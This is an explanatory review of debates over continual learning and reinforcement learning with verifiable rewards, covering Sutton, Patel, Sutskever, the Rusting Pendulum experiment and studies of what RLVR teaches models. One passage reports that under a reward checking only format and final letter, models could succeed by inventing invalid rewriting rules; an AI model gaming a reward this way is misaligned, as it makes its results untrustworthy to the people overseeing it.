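When Patel asked how an agent would pick up everything a new employee learns about clients and colleagues, Sutton answered with the same hypothesis. People become useful at work by experiencing their own part of the world, and nobody could have taught them all of it beforehand. A developer can teach a model what people like on average, but not the preferences of the particular people it will work with. Sutton said that a system that learned continually would store such details in its weights.

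Jeen's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that deep networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. If they converge far enough, a learned simulator might be good enough for most purposes. Jeen still expects some mismatch between simulators and the real world to be inevitable, and so tries to make agents generalise to new conditions without practising in them. A researcher can therefore accept much of Sutton's premise and still try to address the problem before an agent is released.

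The hypothesis is hard to dispute as a statement about size, but it doesn't establish how much the missing parts matter. A model can lack information about nearly everything and still do a job well if it has the information the job depends on. In Patel's example of a biologist whose laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the missing information is most of what the job requires. That is probably not true of converting a spreadsheet from one standard format to another.

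### Who builds the simulator?

Sutton and Javed apply the hypothesis to simulators and to synthetic data, meaning training material that a program generates. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed objected that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a company would first have to hire experts who understood the problem well enough to produce the right data, but it would not need them if the drone learned from its own flights.

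The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed asked how many engineers that had taken. He assumed they had built a simulator, found that it differed too much from real driving, and used feedback from real roads to fix it by hand, probably several times. Sutton added that the car would still meet something unexpected on the road.

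Javed's question about the holiday has lost some force, because an agent synthesised the general environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, and future models may need still less human help. But DeepSeek's staff designed the procedure and decided what it was for. Silver and Sutton had already made a related prediction, that any fixed procedure for generating data would soon fall behind an improving agent.

Sutton's example of other people's minds is harder to answer with better tools. He told the interviewers that their thoughts were what mattered to him at that moment, and that no synthetic data could supply them. A language model can play a plausible investor, and practicing with it may well be useful. But it can't reveal what a particular investor has decided since yesterday, because that information isn't in the training data.

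Javed said that an agent should plan with a simulator, provided that it has learned the simulator from its own experience. The agent can correct such a simulator as soon as events contradict it, whereas a simulator built by people stays wrong until people notice the error. Javed therefore accepts imagined practice as a way of learning, and the remaining dispute is about who corrects the simulator and how quickly. DeepSeek uses a slow version of the same process when it rebuilds employees' failed sessions as training environments, with people making the corrections.

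Sutton's side has not yet built this either, by his own account. He said that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might produce a counterexample. An obvious one is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Javed then restricted the claim to models made of abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.

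### RLVR and the four features of experience

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is a chapter from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. Crouse reported on the chapter in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (April 2025). In it, Silver and Sutton contrast the era of experience they propose with an "era of simulation", when programs mastered closed problems such as Go, and with the "era of human data" that produced language models. They expect experience to have four features, and RLVR has some of them.

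The first is that an agent's experience is a long stream instead of a series of short episodes. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and diet for months and adjusts its advice to long-term trends. RLVR lacks this feature. Its rollouts have become long, but after each one the sandbox resets and the model begins another task with no memory of the last. Learning carries over only through the weights, which stop changing after release.

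RLVR does better on actions and observations, which should connect the agent to its environment and not only to a person typing. Silver and Sutton mention models that run code and see the result, and agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen, as signs that the change has begun. Most training environments now let the model act and observe in these ways, but usually in a copy of an office or a code repository that nobody depends on.

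Silver and Sutton argue that rewards should come from what happens in the environment. These rewards can include human feedback, but not *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its effects. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement, whereas a user's report that the cake was tasty is a *grounded* reward, because it measures a consequence. By this standard, RLVR uses grounded rewards for some tasks, such as when Lean checks a proof or a program crashes, and automated prejudgement for others, such as when a language model marks an essay against a rubric.

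The last feature is reasoning based on the agent's own experience. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan this way, ideally by using a world model to predict the effects of their actions and continually correcting it with new observations. An agent that reasons only as people do inherits their mistakes. They write that an agent trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and that only experiments could have taken it beyond those explanations. RLVR partly meets this condition because it rewards any reasoning that leads to success, and Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek as saying that a model developed problem-solving strategies nobody had taught it. But the reasoning starts from human text, and new observations don't correct it after training ends.

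In their essay, Silver and Sutton are more favorable to RLVR than Sutton is in his interviews. They cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work as evidence that the transition "may have already started", and they think today's technology is strong enough to build on, given the right algorithms. A supporter of training environments could accept most of the essay and regard streams as the main thing those environments lack.

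### A formal case for never stopping

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, turns the big world argument into a claim about deployed systems. It begins with David Abel and colleagues' 2023 definition, under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all finite histories of actions and observations, and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the agent is able to represent. A learning rule

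$$\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\Pi)$$

takes the history so far and gives a probability distribution over policies to use next. An agent has stopped learning if its rule has settled on one policy for all future interactions. The problem is continual if the best agent never settles. "Best" means best among the agents that the available policies and learning rule allow, so a different network or learning rule can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one.

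The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes states that an agent can revisit and an optimal policy it can eventually settle on. Behdin and colleagues instead use a *history process*, in which the environment is a function $e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$ that maps the entire history and the next action to a distribution over observations. After a history $h_t$, every later history begins with $h_t$, so the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

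GRPO compares 8 or 16 attempts at the same task, which is possible only because a training environment can return to the same starting point each time. During deployment, an agent that has sent a tactless email to a customer cannot go back, send 15 other versions to the same customer in the same mood, and compare the replies. Learning during deployment therefore needs another way to judge whether an outcome was better than expected, such as Sutton's value function.

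Irreversible histories do not by themselves make learning endless, and Behdin and colleagues grant that some systems can safely stop. A checkers program that plays perfectly has nothing left to learn. Their claim is about *measurable deployment*, where an agent lacks the capacity or resources to reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. A coding assistant, for example, can record whether programmers accept its suggestions. Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the right behaviour keeps changing in such settings:

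- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. A recommendation system alters the tastes of the people it serves.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
- People change what they want from the system, so the reward itself changes.
- The agent meets situations that its training did not include, a few of them rare and very costly.

Behdin and colleagues conclude from this that no fixed policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation, so the best agent will keep using the reward signal to adjust. This conclusion also assumes that recent rewards help predict what will work next. If conditions changed completely at random from moment to moment, adjusting to the latest reward would be worse than keeping a policy that works well on average. Most workplaces are not like that, and Behdin and colleagues cite 2007 work by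 Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver in which an agent did better by continuing to adjust than by settling on a fixed policy, even though the environment never changed. That agent could not observe its full situation, much as the agent with one number could not store the whole curve.

As Behdin and colleagues say, the argument covers only cases where the signal exists and can be trusted. A robot vacuum cleaner may get thorough feedback in a factory full of sensors and almost none in a home. For a language model, a rejected code suggestion is easy to record, but a user who accepts bad legal advice and closes the window provides no reward signal.

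### The Rusting Pendulum

To demonstrate the effect, Behdin and colleagues modified a standard exercise in which an agent applies torque to a hinged rod, to swing it up from hanging and keep it upright. At each step the agent observes the rod's position and angular velocity $\dot\theta$, and the reward is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,A^2)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $A$ is the torque. The reward is closest to zero when the rod stands still and upright with little effort. In the Rusting Pendulum, the joint also produces a drag of $-b\,\dot\theta$, and the coefficient $b$ grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise. The agent cannot observe $b$ directly.

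In the equation of motion, a torque $A$ contributes $3A/(ml^2)$ to the rod's acceleration, where $m$ is the rod's mass and $l$ its length. Cancelling the drag therefore takes a torque of $A = ml^2\,b\,\dot\theta/3$, which doubles when $b$ doubles. An old policy that learned on a clean joint fails on a rusty one because it pushes too weakly.

One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. For comparison, the researchers took snapshots of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran them without further updates. On the ordinary pendulum, the frozen policies did as well as the learning agent once learning had converged. On the rusting pendulum, the frozen policies' performance deteriorated, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held across 30 runs.

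The two pendulums make a good test because they differ only in the rust, and continued learning has an advantage only on the pendulum with rust. But the experiment deliberately includes a change that makes old policies fail, so it cannot show how common or how fast such changes are in real work. The agent was also very simple, with a linear value function and seven possible torques. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

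### Must the agent itself do the learning?

The frozen policies in this experiment came from snapshots 30,000 steps apart. Behdin and colleagues attribute the policies' failure to the joint rusting faster than the snapshots could account for, which implies that more frequent snapshots should have done better. This points to the most serious gap in the argument. The argument shows that something has to keep changing the policy, but a company can do that by retraining its model every month.

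In response to this objection, Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule under their definition, since it too takes a history and returns a policy. They also accept that retraining can be genuine continual learning if the system triggers it itself. Their complaint is that retraining usually happens outside the agent, when human experts notice that performance has fallen below an acceptable level. Performance then declines until someone intervenes, recovers, and declines again. People also decide when to update the system and in what direction, which limits it to what they understand. An agent exploring another planet, for example, might need to adapt in ways that no expert could specify.

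So the formal definition does not settle whether the learner is the model or the model together with its developer. What remains is a practical argument about delay and expertise, and the cost of delay is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose that a frozen model falls behind an up-to-date one by $d$ dollars a day for every day since its last update. Updating it every $T$ days gives an average loss of $dT/2$ a day. If each update costs $c$ dollars, including testing, the total daily cost is

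$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2c/d}$. With $c = 200$ and $d = 1$, the best interval is 20 days. If updates become a hundred times cheaper, it falls to two days. Learning at every step is the best choice only when updates cost almost nothing or the world changes very fast. On this reckoning Behdin and colleagues have a strong case for shorter cycles wherever a reliable reward is available, and a weaker one for removing people from them.

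The pendulum experiment did not include a frozen policy with a memory. If such a policy had practised at many levels of friction, it could detect that the rod was responding sluggishly and push harder. It would adapt to the rust without changing its weights, which is roughly what Amodei expects language models to do at work. Behdin and colleagues agree that in-context learning can in principle count as a continual learning rule. But they consider it an open question whether a finite context window has room for the exploration that deployment requires and for working out which past actions led to which rewards.

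## The view that training comes first and deployment must follow

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Douglas, Amodei and Sutton, holds a position between theirs. He accepts that models learn from their attempts in training environments, and thinks this makes them competent enough for real work. But he thinks that workers can learn much of what they need to know only on the job, and that a model whose weights stop changing at release cannot retain what it learns there.

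Patel makes the case most fully in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He probably wrote it between February and August 2026, since it quotes his February interview with Amodei, and in his August predictions he says he has already explained why models need continual learning.

### What a model finds out at work

Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets one classroom case study after another but never an internship. RLVR supplies the case studies, which teach a model to get started on an unfamiliar problem, try different approaches and recover when one fails. Deployment then shows what is happening in the organisations that use the model, what they use it for, and which mistakes it tends to make there. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and complains that this work does almost nothing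 to improve the model. The complaint is a little overstated for DeepSeek, which rebuilds some of its employees' failed sessions as training environments, but those sessions are a small sample of what its users do.

Some skills are also very hard to practise in training. Patel asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. An election campaign takes months, depends on people outside the data centre, and happens once. With only one attempt in the group, GRPO's average reward equals that attempt's reward, so the advantage is zero whether the candidate wins or loses. Patel suspects that the difficulty of rerunning tasks has slowed progress even on ordinary websites.

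Patel grants that broad enough training might produce an agent that could run a Senate race from context alone, and calls this an open empirical question. His evidence against it is Amodei's remark about why models get worse in long contexts, from which he infers that skills learned on short tasks may not extend to long ones. This evidence is thin, because the remark is about longer inputs, not new kinds of jobs, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

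Patel's second objection to relying on context is that whatever the model learns in a session disappears unless it gets back into the weights. In an earlier essay, he described writing with a model whose suggestions became good only after he had rewritten four paragraphs, and which lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and calls it a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have set up his tools better. Mowshowitz is probably right about style, which a user can convey with a few samples. But how a company's departments actually deal with one another is harder to write down, and the employees who know may never have tried.

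### A week of work, then an update

Patel imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from them. After a thumbs-up, the developer updates the base model with what the agent learned, perhaps by self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions without the week's context that it made with it. The model gets better at tasks close to those it already knew, then at tasks close to those, and steadily progresses to tasks that can't be checked automatically. Patel expects that by the end of 2027 models will improve mainly through use.

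In this scheme, RLVR has to make the agent good enough for the cycle to start. Suppose users approve only the weeks in which the work succeeded. An agent that succeeds one week in a thousand would need an average of 1,000 weeks of work for each approved week, which no customer would accept, while an agent that succeeds half the time would need two weeks. Patel sees pretraining the same way, as the stage that made a model capable enough to benefit from RLVR.

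The weekly verdict is a weak point, because the user may give a thumbs-up before noticing an error in the accounts. In Patel's sketch, the model also updates its weights using only the approved weeks, so it learns nothing from the rejected ones, which are likely to contain the mistakes that Patel considers so valuable. It would still keep some of this information, because an approved week can include mistakes that the agent made and corrected.

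Sutton's agent would learn at every moment, without waiting for anyone's approval. Patel's agent first learns in context, as Amodei's does, and the developer then consolidates what it learned. Patel's approach therefore needs in-context learning to work well, and he disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether it is enough.

### The dilemma of December 2025

Patel was more critical of RLVR in his essay of 2 December 2025. Labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models skills such as using a browser or making a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this made sense only if human-like learning was far off, because models that could soon learn on the job would not need to be taught these skills beforehand. He also argued that if models won't soon learn this way, we are not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability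 to automate 95% of knowledge work.

Patel supported this with a comparison to robotics. After very little practice, people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control. The hardware is therefore good enough, but robots can't learn as their operators do, so developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. Patel also inferred the labs' beliefs from their spending. A model doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides to automate AI research, so a lab that pays for PowerPoint training presumably expects its models to remain poor at learning by themselves.

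The first half of the dilemma doesn't hold up, because training beforehand may be what makes learning on the job possible, as Patel argues in a later essay. He could reply that he meant only narrow skills, such as using Excel, and not the general ability to work through a problem. But one environment can train both. If Amodei is right about how models generalise, a lab might buy an Excel environment mainly to train the general ability. A company that expects a better learner in two years also has a commercial reason to train narrow skills now, because it still wants to sell a good spreadsheet agent this year.

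The second half is stronger, given Patel's definition of AGI, because most jobs involve skills specific to one workplace. It still holds only if context can't supply those skills and the labs have no faster way to build a model that learns. Patel considered one such way, automating AI research first and letting the automated researchers solve the problem. He found it "super implausible" that they could do so without a child's basic learning abilities.

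A reader of the essay replied that the automated researchers would not need any special insight, only to run and analyse experiments faster. If human-like learning was 5 to 15 years away at the ordinary pace, they might reduce that to one to three years. The reader also suggested that a company's agents could learn collectively even if each one learned slowly. The agents could notice that customers needed some skill, build environments for it and train on them. They might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The reader conceded that this would not work for winning a war, because a thousand copies cannot each be sent to a different war.

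### Sutskever's capable beginner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view about deployment from a different starting point. In Patel's 25 November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the idea of AGI had "overshot the target". Pretraining improves a model at almost everything at once, which encouraged people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job. By that standard a human isn't an AGI, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

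Sutskever would instead build something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", very able and eager but without much knowledge. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether this meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

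Sutskever criticized how labs choose what to teach models. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, so nobody has to think very hard about the selection. Reinforcement learning requires someone to choose the environments, and Sutskever suspects that researchers take inspiration from evaluations, the tests a lab reports when it releases a model, and build training tasks that will make the scores look good. Patel remarked that in this case the researchers are the ones doing the real reward hacking.

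Sutskever illustrated the result with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He offered this as a possible explanation for why a model that does brilliantly on hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. His account of how labs choose environments was based partly on what he had heard. Poor transfer between tasks would produce much the same pattern even if nobody had looked at evaluations when choosing environments.

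Sutskever considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without an external reward, because they can tell at once how well they are driving. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without one.

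Sutskever also answers Amodei's suggestion that people learn quickly because evolution had already given them much of what they need. He finds that plausible for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people may have a better method of learning. Evolution could still have supplied more general abilities that mathematics draws on, so the argument supports his conclusion but doesn't prove it. Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot test them.

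Sutskever and Patel agree about deployment but differ on what has to come before it. In his 2026 essay, Patel treats an agent trained by RLVR as good enough to deploy once someone works out how to update it. Sutskever thinks the current approach will "go some distance and then peter out", and that researchers first need to find a better learning method.

### What changed during 2026

On 7 August 2026 Patel published eight predictions about what would follow once models could learn from use. A valuable part of training would begin at release, so companies would want to release models sooner. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February and released it in June. If its models had been able to learn from customers, Anthropic would have missed four months of that learning, and a competitor with a worse model might have overtaken it. Customers would also find it harder to leave, since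 changing models would be like replacing an employee who had spent months getting to know the company.

In December, Patel had expected the first 1,000 agents doing a consultant's job to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 to learn less, and he thought no company would get far ahead of the others. In August he expected the advantage of being ahead to grow. The two expectations are partly compatible. If what a company's models learn grows with the square root of the number of copies at work, each new copy adds less than the one before, but a company with four times as many copies still learns twice as much.

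The larger change came on 13 November, when Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Patel argued that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding as well as proofs, but an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can measure.

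He also had evidence from the evaluator METR, which spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably due mostly to AI. Patel was one of several people who revised their forecasts around then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of them should have done so months earlier.

His forecasts had changed considerably since June 2025, when *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as humans by 2032. He still described what models lack in almost the same way.

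| Date | What Patel expected | What he thought models lacked |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032 | Continual learning |
| December 2025 | Early versions in 2026, human level perhaps 5 to 10 years later; not all knowledge work automated by 2030 | An efficient way to pick up skills particular to a workplace |
| November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Basic learning abilities |

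The last entry in the right-hand column comes from Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November. He said that models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. But he now expected automated researchers that lacked a child's learning abilities to produce models that had them, a shortcut he had called implausible eleven months earlier.

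This is possible if researchers can measure learning ability. Patel suggests timing how long a system takes to master a video game it has never seen. An automated researcher could then try thousands of changes and keep those that improved the score. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objected that choosing a measure nobody can exploit is most of the work. Players can also restart games, so a system that learned them quickly might still struggle in an office where each mistake has lasting effects.

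*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November, includes the same disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He expected models' need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is automated. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 20%. He doubted that better AI could keep improving itself very far with a fixed supply of computing power and real data, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

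Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern only AI research. People who expect a longer wait often say that the obstacle comes afterwards, when a system has to collect data in other fields, which METR did not study. This is close to Patel's argument about elections and businesses, which his new forecast does not refute. If automated researchers find a much better way to learn, a model may need only an afternoon in a laboratory instead of the thousands of examples it would need now, but it would still have to see how that laboratory prepares its slides.

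## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to other work?

If a model could apply what it learned in coding and mathematics environments to laboratory or legal work, it would have less to learn after release. Such transfer depends on whether RLVR gives a model new abilities and on how far those abilities extend beyond the tasks it practised. Researchers have studied the first question more closely, and much of the debate goes back to the Tsinghua University study that Patel raised with Douglas in 2025.

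### What many attempts reveal

In that study, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has only two problems, and RLVR makes a model much better at one of them while it loses the other.

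| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model. With 100 attempts, the base model scores much higher, because it nearly always solves A and usually finds a solution to B by chance.

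Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three areas, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses did not explain the result.

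They concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, did add some. They also suggested that larger training runs, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might enable RLVR to add new solutions.

The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because a base model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. But if RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do after pretraining, then training environments can't prepare it for work that pretraining barely covered.

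### The reply from longer training

Researchers at NVIDIA replied with ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), they argued that earlier studies had stopped training after only a few hundred steps. They trained their model for thousands of steps and reported that it then solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many times they sampled it.

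Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse. It improved again when they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512.

Larger groups of rollouts could help because they are less likely to miss rare correct solutions. If a model finds a particular solution in 1% of its attempts, 16 rollouts will miss it 85% of the time, and 512 will miss it 0.6% of the time. A missed solution can become less likely, because the update raises the probability of the solutions that succeeded and probabilities must sum to one. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, small groups left some correct choices less likely than at the start, and very large groups eliminated these losses. The usual training settings may therefore explain some of the limit that Yue and colleagues observed. *Aryabhata 2* (2026),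 a model for science and engineering problems, has since combined the two approaches, with a long training stage followed by one with larger groups of rollouts.

### Gains and losses in the same run

An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, helps to reconcile the two sides. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, going through the whole set 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

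The researchers then looked at problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Chance probably contributed to some of the gains, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail it 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

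In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the weights only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More practice on it can't raise that figure, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches. When all eight rollouts fail, GRPO would not update the weights, but the researchers' version gives each failure a reward of −1, which makes the failed approaches less likely and others more likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

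Their final method, which concentrates on problems the model has yet to solve, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is three more problems out of 30, from one small model and one training set, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solved, where training can settle on a wrong approach before any rollout finds the right one.

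### Building new procedures from old steps

All these studies used models whose pretraining text nobody can fully inspect, so a "new" solution might already have been in that text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language and pretraining a model on nothing else. The language consists of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as one that turns "dff" into "b". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and it earned a reward if its steps were in the right format and ended with that letter.

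The model could write at most 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could see that the model had learned to combine steps. Given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it began to rewrite "bae" as "a" directly, a step it had never seen in pretraining.

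Learning from failures was important because the reward did not require each step to be valid, so a model could succeed by making up rules. A model trained only to imitate its own successful rollouts copied many invalid shortcuts along with the useful steps, and its progress stalled. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. Invalid shortcuts were more common in the failures, so GRPO's updates discouraged these shortcuts.

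However, models developed the combined steps reliably only if their pretraining data had often contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before training with GRPO, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time within the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also applied a simplification that training had never required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. However, this shows transfer only to a task very similar to the one practised, since both kinds of simplification replace part of a circuit that always has the same value.

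These problems were hard because of the token limit. Before GRPO, Qwen3-4B had solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so it might have solved many of the longer ones with a higher limit. GRPO taught it a shorter procedure, much as a mathematician who knows a lemma doesn't need to prove it again.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show another way apparently new abilities can arise. They trained models from three families on single operations in unfamiliar symbolic systems, then tested them on two to five operations in a row. In one system, the model adds the positions of lettered rotors, so that "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$. If training raises its accuracy to 70% per step, that probability rises to $0.7^5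 \approx 16.8\%$, about 70 times as high, even though the model has never practised a five-step task.

Before training, the models had failed some of the test tasks in all 128 attempts. After training, they could solve 22.6% of these tasks at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability. A critic could reply that a model with a 0.24% success rate on a task will usually fail all 128 attempts but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. After training, the Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

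Taken together, the 2026 experiments support the claim that RLVR builds new abilities from parts that pretraining must supply. They count against the stronger claim that RLVR only reorders solutions the base model already has. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, also suggests that reinforcement learning may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do. If this is right, practice could teach a model to combine steps in a laboratory analysis, but it would not supply a fact about one laboratory's slides that neither pretraining nor the environment contained.

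### From short tasks to long ones

Wang and colleagues' result is also evidence that practice on short tasks can help with longer ones. If errors are independent and the model can't correct them, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can handle, even if it has learned nothing specific to long tasks.

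Longer tasks may also need skills that short ones never exercise, such as keeping track of an earlier result. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a model trained on single mathematics problems and then tested on contest problems, separately and joined in pairs. Its score rose by 36.6% on the single problems but only 9.1% on the pairs. If these figures are percentage points, a pair counts as solved only when both answers are right, and errors are independent, the score on pairs should have risen by at least 13 points ($0.366^2 \approx 0.134$). The need to get both answers right would then not fully explain the smaller gain.

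Patel's inference from Amodei's remark about long contexts, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is much weaker evidence. Amodei offered a possible explanation and reported no experiment, and the length of an input is different from the length of a job. An agent can work for a week with a short context if it keeps good notes, and answering a single question about a long book takes a long context but little planning. *R-Horizon* did measure performance on longer tasks, although solving two contest problems is very different from running a business.

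### METR's time horizons

METR tests much longer tasks, most of them in software. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the plot with tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

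The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Few of the older tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and for some of those METR had to guess how long a person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put the 12-hour estimate anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

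These results make it hard to argue that RLVR has left models limited to short tasks. They don't show that models learned to do long tasks by practicing only short ones, because developers have also been lengthening the training tasks. Rollouts for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, for example, run to more than 100,000 tokens.

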